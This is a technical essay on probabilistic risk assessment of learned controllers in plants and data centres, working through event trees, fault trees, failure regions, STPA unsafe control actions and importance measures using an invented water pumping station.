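# Probabilistic risk assessment of rare failures in learned controllers for critical infrastructure

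## Learned controllers and the basics of probabilistic risk assessment

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is a method for estimating how dangerous a technical plant is. An analyst lists the sequences of events that could end in an accident, then estimates how often each sequence will occur and how much harm it will do. The method developed around nuclear power stations, and other industries with rare but severe accidents have since adopted it. It relies heavily on experience with ordinary hardware such as relays, valves and pumps, which have failed enough times, in enough places, for engineers to know their approximate failure rates.

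A learned controller is a program that issues control commands and learned its behaviour from data or simulated trial and error, rather than following rules written by an engineer as a conventional controller does. Learned controllers now move valves in chemical plants and set the airflow in data centres. They have very little operating history, and their worst errors may be so rare that nobody has yet seen one. A risk assessment of the plant must still include a probability for those errors.

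### What makes a controller a learned one

Most plant automation follows fixed rules. The commonest device is the PID controller (proportional-integral-derivative), which computes its output *u* from the gap *e* between the setpoint, which is the value the operator wants, and the value a sensor measures:

*u* = *K*₁ · *e* + *K*₂ · ∫*e* d*t* + *K*₃ · d*e*/d*t*

The terms depend on the size of the gap, its accumulated history and how fast it is changing. An engineer picks the constants, and anyone with the formula can then work out the response to any gap, including gaps that have never occurred at the plant.

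A learned controller replaces the formula with a policy, which is a function from the state of the plant to a command. In most recent systems the policy is a neural network with far too many constants for anyone to set by hand. In Meta's *simulator based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024), the state consists of the power draw of the servers and sensor readings for the air inside and outside the building, and the command is a setpoint for the flow of cooling air. Meta's engineers trained the policy by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out commands and scores each result with a number called the reward. The program started from historical weather and load conditions, tried many commands in a physics-based simulator of the building, kept the pairs of state and command that earned the highest reward, and refitted the network to those pairs.

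Engineers chose the reward and built the simulator, but nobody chose the airflow for a hot, dry afternoon with half the servers idle. An engineer can find that airflow by running the network on that case, and can check as many other cases as she has time for. She has a short description that covers every case for a PID controller, but not for the network.

Some systems are hard to classify as fixed-rule or learned. Many PID controllers tune their own constants from plant data, but they are still fixed-rule devices because the formula determines every response. Model predictive control is harder to classify. The controller repeatedly solves an optimisation problem over the coming minutes or hours and carries out only the first step of the solution, often using a plant model that engineers fitted to data. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) cites a well-documented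 use of model predictive control at Google's data centres, with a cost reduction of 17.9%. If the fitted model is a few coefficients in an equation that engineers can inspect, an analyst loses little by treating the system as fixed-rule. If it is a large neural network, the commands depend on training about as much as they do in reinforcement learning, so the system should be classed as a learned controller.

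The word "adapt" is also ambiguous. Heat Pumping Technologies' *AI-Driven Predictive Control for Data Center HVAC Systems* contrasts fixed logic with an AI agent that can continually adapt its decisions to the current state of the system. A policy can do that without changing, since it produces different commands for different states. But if a program keeps training while it runs the plant, last month's evidence concerns a policy that no longer exists. An analyst can study a frozen policy as she would any other component with a version number.

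Predictive-maintenance tools also learn from plant data, but they issue no commands. A typical tool uses vibration readings from a pump bearing to estimate when the bearing will wear out, and the result is a work order. If the estimate is wrong, the pump stops sooner than the maintenance crew expected. Any competent risk assessment of the plant already includes pump stoppages, so the tool changes how often a known event occurs without adding a new one.

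Advice to operators is harder to separate from control, since the same program can supply advice one month and commands the next. This is roughly what happened at the Yokkaichi plant of ENEOS Materials, a Japanese maker of synthetic rubber. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a conference report that the automation company Yokogawa sponsored, describes a six-month period in which operators reviewed the program's recommendations and typed the ones they accepted into the plant's control system. Afterwards the engineers let the program set the valves directly. Even if the algorithm stayed the same, the program became a controller at that point because its output took effect without anyone's approval. A program that sets a target for a conventional loop, as Meta's does, counts as a controller for the same reason.

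### Where learned controllers run today

The longest published record of a learned controller in heavy industry seems to be from a plant in Yokkaichi, where the controller runs part of a distillation column that purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. Operators used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while recovering as much waste heat as possible. In *"A world's first" is now routine*, a Yokogawa customer story, the plant's staff recall trying and failing to automate those valves with conventional and advanced process control. Yokogawa's engineers then built a simulator of the column and trained a policy on it with FKDPP, a reinforcement-learning algorithm the company had developed with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology.

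In January and February 2022, the program controlled the column for 35 days (840 hours) without a manual takeover. Yokogawa (2023) announced the program's formal adoption after a field test of almost a year. By 2026, according to Control Global, an ENEOS manager reported more than four years of operation without model-related problems; steam use in the first year was about 40% lower than under manual control.

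The figures come from the vendor, its customer and a publication produced with the vendor's support, and no outside party seems to have checked them. Yokogawa says a revised model went into service in April 2022, after the 35-day run, so the hours before and after that date were run under different policies.

A second installation handles more dangerous material. Yokogawa (2025) reported that several FKDPP agents now directly control acid gas removal at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, which uses an amine solution to strip hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide out of natural gas. The engineers introduced the agents in three phases and connected them to the plant's existing control system to keep its safety functions. In early results, the process used 10% to 15% less amine and steam, though a detailed evaluation was still under way. Yokogawa has since begun moving the technique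 from joint projects into its standard products. A Japanese press release, *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026), announced a version of the company's CENTUM plant control system that includes AI functions as standard, on sale from 19 November 2026.

Data centres have more installations of learned controllers, and the literature on them is more confusing. Meta has let a learned policy set the supply airflow in one pilot region since 2021, saving an average of 20% in fan energy and 4% in water. In 2024 it was extending the method to its other existing sites. *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a paper from the 2025 ICLR machine-learning conference, describes closed-loop control of the air-cooling units in a large production data centre, in which the program sends commands straight to the equipment and gets the resulting sensor readings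 straight back. The paper reports 2,000 hours of experiments. FLUIX AI (2026), which sells cooling software, announced in a press release that the operator TenHats had contracted to keep its product in continuous autonomous control of a data centre's cooling, within limits that operators approve.

Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) finds that operators increasingly use machine learning for cooling, while *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026) describes deep reinforcement learning in production-scale data centres as still in its early stages. These findings are compatible because Uptime Institute counts all types of machine learning. The best-known example of machine learning in cooling is the 40% cut in cooling energy that Google reported in 2016. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* attributes the cut to neural-network recommendations, so it was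 closer to advice than to control under the definition used here. The paper also notes later criticism that Google's claim lacked peer review and could not be reproduced.

Much other work remains in simulation. *LC-Opt* (2025), a simulated benchmark for the liquid cooling of supercomputers, sets out the steps needed before a policy could control real equipment. One of them is shadow mode, in which the program receives live sensor data and computes commands but only logs them for comparison with those of the existing system.

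Work on learned controllers for transmission grids and nuclear power stations appears to be almost entirely in simulation. The best-known test bed for grids is Learning to Run a Power Network, a series of competitions begun by the French grid operator RTE in 2019, in which contestants' programs control a simulated network. Reactor studies also tend to train and test controllers on plant simulators. No operator of a grid or a commercial reactor seems to have announced an installation like the one at Yokkaichi, where a learned program has operated equipment through years of normal service. This is only weak evidence that no such installation exists, because both industries publish little about their control rooms.

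Where learned controllers run real plants, older protections stay in place. At Yokkaichi, rule-based limits constrain the program's output. The column's alarms and interlocks (devices that stop or block equipment when a reading passes a limit) remain active, and operators can switch the program off and return to conventional control. The ENEOS manager's principle was that the AI model was "never the only safety barrier". A barrier here is any device, program or person that can stop an unsafe command from causing harm.

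One of his colleagues went further, putting the model's reliability at 100% in Yokogawa's customer story. According to the same interview, operators phoned during the 35-day run to ask whether they could stop the program, because it was moving the valves in ways they hadn't thought of. A risk analyst can't use a figure of 100%, because she needs a probability, however small, that the program issues an unsafe command, and a probability that each barrier behind it fails.

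### Three questions and a pumping station

The usual definition of risk in this field goes back to Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick, who published *On the Quantitative Definition of Risk* in 1981. To know the risk of a plant, they argued, an analyst has to answer three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and how bad would it be? Every answer to the first is a scenario, *s*. Each scenario has a likelihood, *p*, and a consequence, *x*, and the risk is the complete list of these triplets:

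*R* = {⟨*sᵢ*, *pᵢ*, *xᵢ*⟩}

Kaplan and Garrick were wary of multiplying each likelihood by its consequence and adding up the products. A leak that costs £10,000 and happens every year has an expected cost of £10,000 a year. So does a disaster that costs £1 billion and happens once in 100,000 years. A single total treats the two as equal, although few city councils would. Listing each scenario with its own likelihood and consequence preserves the difference.

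Plant-wide PRA began with the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which a group led by Norman Rasmussen produced for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The study estimated the chance of a core meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. In 1978 a review group concluded that the study had greatly understated its uncertainties, and the Commission withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary. Regulators returned to the method after the Three Mile Island accident of March 1979, in which human error worsened a small loss of coolant, a sequence much like those the study had stressed.

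The study's main tools, the event tree and the fault tree, are still the standard ones. An invented pumping station, with numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic simple, illustrates both.

A city draws its water through a trunk main, a large pipe that runs from the treatment works to the districts. A learned controller with a frozen policy sets the speeds of the pumps that feed the main. About 50 times a year something disturbs the flow: a fire crew opens several hydrants, say, or a pump drops out. Each disturbance is a demand on the controller, meaning an occasion on which it must respond correctly. With unknown probability *p* it issues an unsafe command instead, for instance a sharp rise in pump speed that drives the pressure in the pipe too high. (This *p* belongs to the controller alone and is not the general *pᵢ* of Kaplan and Garrick's list.)

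Two barriers protect the main if the controller issues an unsafe command. A trip relay cuts power to the pumps when the outlet pressure passes a limit. If the pressure keeps rising, a relief valve opens and lets water out. Each barrier has a probability of failure on demand of 0.01, or one failure in 100 demands. If both fail after an unsafe command, the main bursts. The example leaves out the damaging pressure wave that a sudden pump stop can send down a real main.

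The city tolerates one burst in 100,000 years, a frequency of 0.00001 a year. At that rate, the pipe has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of bursting over 50 years of service, and a country with 1,000 such stations would see a burst about once a century.

**The event tree.** An event tree starts from an initiating event, the first departure from normal running that could grow into an accident if nothing stopped it, and works forward in time. It forks wherever a component can either do its job or fail. Here the initiating event is a disturbance, 50 times a year. At the first fork the controller issues a safe command, with probability 1 − *p*, and the sequence ends without harm; or it issues an unsafe one, which happens 50*p* times a year. Along the unsafe branch the relay comes next. In 99 cases out of 100 it stops the pumps, and the city loses pressure for a while. In the remaining case the sequence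 reaches the relief valve, which opens 99 times out of 100 and floods a street or a drainage channel. Only when the valve stays shut too does the main burst. Multiplying along that last path gives the burst frequency:

50 × *p* × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.005*p* a year

The first factor is a frequency, in events per year, and the others are probabilities, so the product is also a frequency. The city tolerates at most 0.00001 bursts per year, so 0.005*p* must not exceed 0.00001, which limits *p* to 0.002. That is one unsafe command in 500 disturbances, or about one every ten years.

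The four paths through the tree, with their frequencies and outcomes, make up the station's list of triplets. The third column shows the frequencies for a controller that only just meets the requirement.

| What happens | Frequency per year | If *p* = 0.002 | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe command | 50(1 − *p*) | 49.9 | None |
| Unsafe command, relay stops the pumps | 49.5*p* | 0.099, about once in 10 years | Loss of pressure in the city |
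| Unsafe command, relay fails, relief valve opens | 0.495*p* | 0.00099, about once in 1,000 years | Local flooding |
| Unsafe command, relay and relief valve both fail | 0.005*p* | 0.00001, once in 100,000 years | Burst main |

A program that controls a city's water can be allowed one error in 500 disturbances only because the relay and the valve together reduce the chance that an unsafe command bursts the main by a factor of 10,000. Without these barriers, every unsafe command would burst the main, so 50*p* would have to stay below 0.00001, which would limit the controller to one error in five million disturbances.

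That factor assumes independence. Strictly, the third number in the product should be the probability that the relay fails given that the controller has just issued an unsafe command, and the fourth should be the probability that the valve fails given both the unsafe command and the relay failure. Using 0.01 for each assumes that an unsafe command makes neither barrier more likely to fail, and that the failure of one barrier does not make the other more likely to fail. This would be false if, for example, a single faulty pressure sensor served both the controller and the relay.

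**The fault tree.** The event tree takes the relay's 0.01 as given. To find out where such a number comes from, analysts draw a fault tree, which runs the other way: it starts from a failure, the top event, and works back to the causes that could produce it. An OR gate joins causes of which any one is enough, and an AND gate joins causes that must all be present. The relay might fail to stop the pumps because its sensor reads too low (*S*) or because its contacts have stuck (*K*). The relief valve might stay shut because it has seized (*V*) or because a maintenance crew left it isolated from the pipe (*I*). These are basic events, at which the analyst stops, ideally because somebody has counted how often they occur. If *C* stands for an unsafe command, the tree for a burst main reads, with multiplication for AND and addition for OR:

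burst = *C* · (*S* + *K*) · (*V* + *I*) = *CSV* + *CSI* + *CKV* + *CKI*

Each of the four products on the right is a minimal cut set, a combination of basic events that is enough to cause the top event, with no event that could be left out. The combination *CSKV* would also burst the main, but it is not minimal, because *CSV* does so without the stuck contacts. When all the probabilities are small, analysts add those of the minimal cut sets to get a close estimate of the top event's probability. A real plant can have many thousands of minimal cut sets, and analysts study their structure as much as their total probability. A cut set with a single member, for instance, means that one fault alone can cause the accident.

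Every cut set on the pumping station's list contains *C*, so halving the controller's error probability *p* would halve the frequency of every path to a burst. Better maintenance of the relief valve would reduce only the probabilities of *V* and *I*. *C* is also the only event on the list that the analyst cannot break down in the usual way. Utilities and manufacturers have counted stuck contacts and seized valves across many similar devices, but a neural network has no parts with their own failure records, and this one runs at only one station. The calculation therefore leaves *p* without a numerical value.

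## What counts as a failure of a learned controller

The relief valve at the pumping station can fail because springs weaken and metal corrodes, and each valve ages differently. A neural network with fixed weights (the constants set in training) does not age. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, a paper on aircraft systems, describes such a network as deterministic, meaning that the same input always produces the same output, so a response that is wrong today will be wrong whenever that input recurs. It therefore isn't obvious what an error probability *p* of 0.002 would mean for the station's controller.

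### Where the randomness comes from

Engineers have long argued about whether a program's failures can be treated as random. The National Research Council's *Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants* (1997) records the view that a program either works or doesn't, so its reliability is either one or zero. The usual reply is that the randomness comes from the inputs. A program may produce errors only in certain regions of its input space, which one researcher named "error crystals", and it fails when the changing inputs enter one of them.

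Such a region is a failure region, the set of situations in which a given controller issues an unsafe command. The operating profile describes how often each kind of situation arises in real service. The error probability is the total weight that the profile gives to the failure region:

*p* = Σ *P*(*x*), summed over every situation *x* in the failure region

Here *P*(*x*) is the probability that the next demand takes the form *x*. Pai uses this formula for trained networks, and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, gives it for software in general. Zhao also separates uncertainty about which situations will arise from uncertainty about which situations trigger a failure. More study can reduce an assessor's uncertainty about the failure region, but even if she knew the region completely, she wouldn't know whether the next disturbance would fall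 inside it.

A situation at the pumping station includes the disturbance, the water level in the tanks, the speeds of the pumps, the condition of the sensors and the course of events over the next few minutes, during which the controller issues many commands. The table below sorts the 50 disturbances a year into four kinds and uses an assumed share of each kind that lies in the failure region, though nobody at the station knows the actual shares.

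| Disturbance | Times per year | Weight in the profile | Share in the failure region | Contribution to *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire crew opens hydrants | 30 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| Pump drops out | 15 | 0.30 | 0.001 | 0.0003 |
| Factory shuts its intake | 4 | 0.08 | 0.0025 | 0.0002 |
| Hydrants open while a pump is out | 1 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.001 |
| All disturbances | 50 | 1 | | 0.0015 |

The controller meets the requirement, since *p* is below 0.002. Two-thirds of *p* comes from a combination that arises once a year.

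Suppose the controller's weights stay the same, but the pumps get older and a run of dry summers brings more fires. The combination now arises three times a year, and hydrants open 28 times a year with all pumps running. The combination's contribution to *p* triples to 0.003, and *p* rises to 0.0035. The controller now issues an unsafe command about every 6 years on average instead of every 13, and the burst frequency of 0.005*p* rises from 0.0000075 a year to 0.0000175, well over the city's limit.

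The shares in the fourth column can also change. If most fires shift from the afternoon to the night, when the tanks are fuller, the mix of hydrant disturbances changes and more of them may fall in the failure region. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026), which applies the same method to language models, deals with this by defining each kind so that an assessor has no reason to think one demand of that kind is harder than another. The station's engineers would probably have to split "hydrants open" by hour and tank level, and each split leaves fewer past cases per kind.

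A log of past disturbances is the natural source for the weights, but if it contains no examples of a rare kind of disturbance, as may happen, an analyst can use the PRA. Records of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describe a demonstration for a control system at the Advanced Test Reactor in Idaho, in which researchers derived the test inputs from accident scenarios in a PRA.

The formula implies that the number of faults is a poor guide to *p*. Zhao cites a study of nine large IBM software products in which about a third of the known faults each showed up, on average, once in roughly 5,000 years of use. Removing 100 such faults would lower the failure rate by 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that shows up every five years would lower it by 0.2.

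A probability per demand also leaves out errors the controller makes when there is no disturbance. The station's controller runs all day, and it could raise the pressure during normal operation. That error would itself be an initiating event, and the analyst would need its frequency per year. The invented station has no such errors, but a real assessment would have to consider them.

All of this applies to fixed-rule devices too, though their failure regions are often simple enough for an engineer to write down. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation commissioned, accepts that the failures of a pre-trained AI component are systematic in principle. It still recommends treating them as random, because in practice nobody can say precisely which inputs lead to failure.

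### Modes, causes and effects

A failure mode is a distinct way in which a component fails to do what the plant needs. In one failure mode at the station, the controller raises the pump speed when the outlet pressure is already high. Its cause might be a gap in the training data, and its effect is excess pressure in the main.

The same event can be a failure mode in one analysis and a cause in another. *An Integrated Framework for Risk Assessment of High Safety-significant Safety-related Digital Instrumentation* (Bao, Shorthill et al., 2022) illustrates this with a doorbell. For the doorbell as a whole, the failure mode is silence when somebody presses the button, and the mechanism behind it is a switch that doesn't make contact. For the switch, the failure mode might be a build-up of electrical resistance at the contact, which would only be a cause of the silence in an analysis of the doorbell.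 An analyst therefore has to decide which component she is describing before she lists its failure modes. If she enters a mode and its cause as two separate events that can each start the same accident, she counts that accident twice.

The most familiar cause of failure in a learned controller is an input unlike the training data. If the simulated disturbances at the station never combined open hydrants with a lost pump, the network still produces a pump speed for that case, but training did not ensure that this speed is sensible. Adelard notes that unexpected behaviour is more likely on poorly represented inputs, such as those that arise when other components have failed. This weakness is serious because accident sequences consist largely of component failures.

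A faulty sensor can lead a well-trained controller to issue an unsafe command. If a blocked pressure sensor reads 4 bar while the main is at 6, the controller raises the pump speed, which would be right at 4 bar. *An Integrated Framework for Risk Assessment of Safety-related Digital Instrumentation and Control* (Shorthill, Chen and colleagues, 2024) examines a slower version of this problem in a machine-learning control system for EBR-II, an experimental reactor in Idaho. In one case, the temperature reading from the upper plenum, the space above the core, drifts while the reactor runs steadily, and the paper traces the drift's effect on the program's prediction of the temperature at the centre of the fuel.

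Differences between the simulator and the plant harm the policy earlier, during training. The simulated pumps might reach a new speed in two seconds, based on the manufacturer's figures for new equipment, while the real pumps take ten. A policy trained on the simulated pumps would increase the speed again when the pressure was still low after two seconds, causing an overshoot. Meta and Yokogawa both trained their policies in simulators, so their engineers faced the same risk.

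The reward can also omit a constraint. Suppose it penalises electricity use and low pressure but not abrupt changes in pump speed. The highest-scoring policy may then change pump speeds abruptly, because nothing in the reward favours a gentler policy. Adelard discusses this as a problem of requirements, since a system can meet its stated requirements and still do something undesirable.

Unstable feedback is harder to find because each command may look reasonable, and an engineer who checked the network one reading at a time would miss its causes. For example, a pressure-regulating valve further down the main closes a little when the pressure rises. This pushes up the pressure at the station, so the controller slows the pumps. The valve then opens again, and the controller speeds them up. With enough delay between the valve and the controller, the swings grow. The control-loop diagram in *Developing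 STPA Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) includes feedback delays and conflicting commands from a second controller among the possible causes of unsafe commands.

Retraining can also change *p*. Suppose the engineers retrain the network to fix its weakness on the combination of hydrants and a lost pump, and cut the share of those cases in the failure region from 0.05 to 0.01. This lowers *p* by 0.0008. But changing the weights can alter the response to any input, as Adelard warns, and so may introduce new errors. If 0.003 of the ordinary hydrant cases now fall in the failure region, up from none, they add 0.0018 to *p*. Under the original profile, *p* rises from 0.0015 to 0.0025, and the controller no longer meets the requirement it met before retraining.

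Adelard classifies such problems using medical terms. A *pathology* is an unwanted behaviour of the AI that can result in an error, such as hallucination, confirmation bias or data drift. Its *causes* are problems in the algorithm, data or software that arose from gaps in development or assurance, and its *symptoms* are signs that an operator or another program could observe.

Of Adelard's three examples, only data drift, a change in the inputs over time, applies easily to a pump controller. In the terms used here it is a cause, a gradual form of inputs unlike the training data. Hallucination means plausible but false output from a generative model such as a chatbot. Adelard points out that a classifier doesn't hallucinate, although it may lean systematically towards a wrong answer. Confirmation bias has no clear counterpart in a program that sets pump speeds. The examples also omit simulator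 error and unstable feedback, so for now the list is too short to serve as a checklist. Adelard calls for research to establish a broader set of pathologies, with guidewords for hazard analysis. The idea of a symptom is more useful, because some pathologies have no distinguishable symptom. For example, a pump speed that is slightly too high looks like any other pump speed.

### Four kinds of unsafe control action

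An analyst can get a more complete list by starting from the commands and then looking for causes. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) takes this approach. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) sets out the method for systems with a lot of software, and *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) divides it into four steps.

The analyst first defines which losses matter, which hazards could lead to them, and where the system ends. At the station, the loss is a burst main and the hazard is excess pressure. She then draws the control structure, in which operators give the controller a target pressure, the controller sets the pump speeds, and a sensor returns the outlet pressure. Third, she looks for ways each command could be unsafe. Fourth, she works out what could lead to each unsafe command, including the causes described above.

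The third step covers four kinds of failure. A controller may fail to give a command that the plant needs, or give one that creates a hazard. It may also give a needed command too early, too late or in the wrong order, or apply it for too long or too short a time. The fourth kind applies only to continuous actions, such as a gradual increase in speed.

Whether a command is unsafe depends on the circumstances. Training slides from Japan's Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA) give the example of a chemical reactor whose computer commands the water valve to close while the catalyst valve is open. The slides break this statement into four parts: the source (the controller), the type (given or not given), the command, and the context that makes it hazardous. Without the context, "closes the water valve" describes a normal operation.

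At the station the four kinds might read as follows, each with a letter for the fault tree.

| Kind | Unsafe control action | Basic event |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | Controller does not lower pump speed while pressure is climbing towards the limit | *N* |
| Wrongly given | Controller raises pump speed when pressure is already high | *G* |
| Wrong timing | Controller lowers pump speed, but only after pressure has passed the limit | *T* |
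| Wrong duration | Controller begins a needed increase in speed and continues it after pressure has reached the target | *D* |

Leveson presents STPA as a replacement for fault trees, but other engineers have joined the two. In the method of Bao and colleagues, the analyst first builds the tree from hardware failures alone and leaves a placeholder for the software. She then fills the placeholder with unsafe control actions. At the station the placeholder is *C*, the unsafe command, and an OR gate now joins the four events beneath it:

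burst = (*N* + *G* + *T* + *D*) · (*S* + *K*) · (*V* + *I*)

The four minimal cut sets of the original tree become 16. If the analyst assigns each bad episode to its first unsafe action, the four probabilities add up to *p*. Each event also has its own failure region, so the formula for *p* applies to each separately.

The tree includes only actions that can lead to the top event. If the controller slows the pumps too far during a fire, the fire crew may run out of water, which is dangerous but doesn't burst the main. That action belongs in a second tree, with loss of pressure as its top event.

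Bao and colleagues also separate errors inside the controller from bad information that reaches it. In their example, a controller should turn on a lamp at sunset. A small processor combines a light reading with a clock and passes the result to the controller. If somebody has set the time zone wrongly, the processor reports sunset at midday and the controller turns on the lamp as programmed, so repairing the controller would not fix the problem. In the station's tree, an incorrect low pressure reading that reaches the controller would get its own basic event, *L*, next to *N*, *G*, *T* and *D*, which would then cover only what the controller does with correct readings.

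STPA identifies the events but doesn't estimate their probabilities, so there are now five unknown probabilities instead of one. The five events are easier to investigate, because an engineer can search directly for late speed reductions, for example, but not for "unsafe commands".

### When every command meets its specification

In September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed on a wet runway at Warsaw in a crosswind. Its software blocked the braking systems until sensors indicated that the aircraft was on the ground, because reverse thrust in the air is dangerous. According to lecture slides by Thomas (2018), the conditions were a load of 6.3 tons on each main landing-gear strut and wheels turning at 72 knots or more. The aircraft came down on one side first and its wheels slid on the water. The wheel brakes stayed off for 4 seconds and the thrust reversers for 9, by which time the aircraft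 was 1,525 metres down a 2,800-metre runway. Two people died. Thomas stresses that the software did not fail and worked exactly as designed.

In the terms used here, the software had a failure region that contained landings on one wheel first and landings on a film of water. The region had existed since engineers chose the thresholds. An analyst using STPA would record the event as a command not given when the aircraft needed it. Airbus later made the region smaller by lowering the load threshold to 2 tons.

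A learned controller can produce a similar case at the pumping station. The specification requires an outlet pressure between 4 and 6 bar. The policy has learned to save electricity by letting the pressure fall to 4 bar and raising it back to 6, hundreds of times a day. Every command meets the specification, but after some years the repeated stress cracks an old section of pipe and the main bursts.

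A risk assessment needs to define failure as not doing what the plant needs, because the city wants to know how often the main will burst. If failure meant a departure from the specification, the controller would not have failed and the burst would appear nowhere in the fault tree. Defining failure by what the plant needs puts the cycling inside the failure region, but this definition is harder to apply. Zhao uses the term *oracle* for the procedure that decides whether a failure has occurred, and warns that it can miss failures. An oracle that checks each pressure reading against the limits of 4 and 6 bar would pass this controller every day until the pipe broke. The engineers also cannot rely on writing a complete specification in advance because, as Adelard observes, if they could state the right response to every possible input, they could probably do the job without AI.

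The barriers don't prevent this failure either, because the trip relay and the relief valve respond only to pressure above the limit, and the cycling stays within it. An ordinary unsafe command bursts the main only if both barriers fail, which has a 1 in 10,000 chance, but the cycling can crack the main even when both barriers work. If it did so once every 50,000 years, that alone would be twice the burst frequency the city tolerates.

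## Ranking failure modes by their consequences

The pumping station's analyst now has a list of ways the controller can fail, but no probabilities for them. She can still rank the failure modes by assuming that each one happens and working out how bad the result would be. This is a form of screening, a coarse first pass used to decide which failure modes get detailed analysis. If a mode would do little harm even if it happened all the time, its probability hardly matters.

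### A controller that always fails

For commands that raise the pressure too far, the assumption sets *p* to 1 in the event tree. The burst frequency of 0.005*p* becomes 0.005 a year, or one burst in 200 years. That is 500 times the city's limit of 0.00001, so the mode stays in the analysis.

No city would keep such a controller for long, because the relay would cut power to the pumps almost every week. But the analyst doesn't have to expect the figure to be accurate, because it is an upper bound. She can calculate it from the number of disturbances and the reliability of the barriers without knowing anything about the neural network.

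Suppose the controller runs three pumps where two would do. The pressure stays steady and within its range, and the only result is a larger electricity bill. Even if the controller did this every hour of the year, the main would burst no more often, so the analyst sets this failure mode aside for now. Dropping it permanently requires a written record of the reasons.

The same test can raise the rank of a failure mode that looks mild, such as slowing the pumps too far while a fire crew is drawing water. A burst main is worse, but two barriers protect against it. Neither barrier responds to low pressure, and hydrants are open in 31 of the 50 disturbances a year, so a controller that always slowed the pumps too far in those disturbances would leave fire crews short of water 31 times a year.

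Screening by consequence cannot distinguish between failure modes that lead to the same outcome. Each of the four unsafe control actions in the station's fault tree would cause 0.005 bursts a year if it occurred at every disturbance. All four therefore stay in the analysis, and the analyst cannot use the screening to decide which to investigate first.

### Two measures of importance

Analysts who have a full PRA usually rank components by two standard ratios. Let *R* be the baseline risk, such as the expected number of accidents per year, *R*₁ the risk if the component always fails, and *R*₀ the risk if it never fails.

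Risk achievement worth (RAW) = *R*₁ / *R*

Fussell–Vesely importance (F-V) = (*R* − *R*₀) / *R*

RAW is the factor by which the risk would grow if the component stopped working altogether. F-V is the share of the present risk that involves the component's failure. In a fault tree, this is the share from minimal cut sets that contain that failure.

Uncertainty about *p* affects the two ratios very differently. In a hypothetical chemical plant, a learned controller that always failed would add 0.001 accidents a year to the 0.0001 from other causes. The baseline is then 0.0001 + 0.001*p* accidents a year.

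| Controller's *p* | Baseline risk per year | RAW | F-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.0001001 | 11.0 | 0.001 |
| 0.001 | 0.000101 | 10.9 | 0.01 |
| 0.01 | 0.00011 | 10.0 | 0.09 |

*p* grows a hundredfold from the first row to the last. RAW falls by less than a tenth, because *R*₁ doesn't contain *p* and other causes make up most of the baseline. F-V grows about 90-fold, because its numerator is proportional to *p*. An analyst who can't tell which row describes her controller can therefore estimate its RAW fairly well but has little idea of its F-V.

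The advantage disappears when the controller is involved in most of the baseline risk. At the pumping station, every path to a burst includes an unsafe command, so RAW is 0.005/(0.005*p*), or 1/*p*, and the analyst would need to know *p*, which she doesn't. F-V is 1 whatever *p* is. She can instead divide *R*₁ by the city's limit, which gives the factor of 500.

RAW is also easy to misread. At the station it is 500 if *p* is 0.002, and 5,000 if better training reduces *p* to 0.0002. The better controller has the higher score because RAW measures how much the plant depends on a component, not how likely the component is to fail.

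### The US rule for nuclear plants

Both measures have a regulatory use in the United States under 10 CFR 50.69, a 2004 federal rule titled *Risk-informed categorization and treatment of structures, systems and components*. US reactor operators must give equipment classed as "safety-related" special treatment, such as extra testing and quality assurance. The rule lets an operator choose to re-sort the equipment by how much it contributes to safety. Safety-related equipment of low significance is then exempt from many of the special requirements, though the operator must still have reasonable confidence that it will work.

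The rule contains no numerical thresholds. It requires a peer-reviewed PRA of the plant and a panel of experts who make the final classification. The numbers come from the Nuclear Energy Institute's *10 CFR 50.69 SSC Categorization Guideline* (2005), written by the industry's trade association. Analysts calculate the measures twice, once for the frequency of damage to the reactor core and once for the frequency of a large early release of radioactivity. A component becomes a candidate for high significance if it meets any one of these tests:

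- The F-V values of all its failure modes add up to more than 0.005.
- The RAW of any of its own failure modes exceeds 2.
- The RAW of a common-cause failure that includes it (the failure of several components from one shared cause) exceeds 20.

The guideline's example is a valve with six entries in the PRA, including failure to open, maintenance and failures shared with two similar valves. No entry has an F-V above 0.004, but they add up to 0.0108, so the valve counts as a candidate. The valve's own RAW is only 1.7, but the RAW for all three valves failing together is 54, which would have been enough by itself to make the valve a candidate.

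If a component falls below every threshold, analysts repeat the calculation with the probabilities of human error and common-cause failure set at the high and low ends of their plausible ranges. They also examine what other protection remains if the component fails. The expert panel may then raise the component's class, but it is not allowed to lower the class of a component that the main PRA ranked high.

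The thresholds are weakly justified. In *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2000), the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which advises the NRC, called the definition of importance "somewhat arbitrary". It noted that other applications used different cut-offs, such as an F-V of 0.1 or a RAW of 100, and that nobody knew how these choices related to the frequency of core damage. The committee also warned that gaps in a PRA distort the measures. A guessed *p* for a learned controller would be such a gap, and it would also affect the F-V of every other component.

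For pipes, the industry has gone further and left failure frequency out. According to the NRC's *Safety Evaluation for a Topical Report* (2025), every operator that had applied to use 50.69 relied on a method that assumes a pipe breaks, with probability 1.0, and ranks it by the chance that core damage follows. The NRC reasons that the ranking determines how an operator inspects and repairs the pipe, which changes how often such pipes break. That change could invalidate a ranking based on past break rates, but not one based on consequences. The problem is more acute for a learned controller, because retraining can change *p* overnight while the damage a burst main does to a city stays the same.

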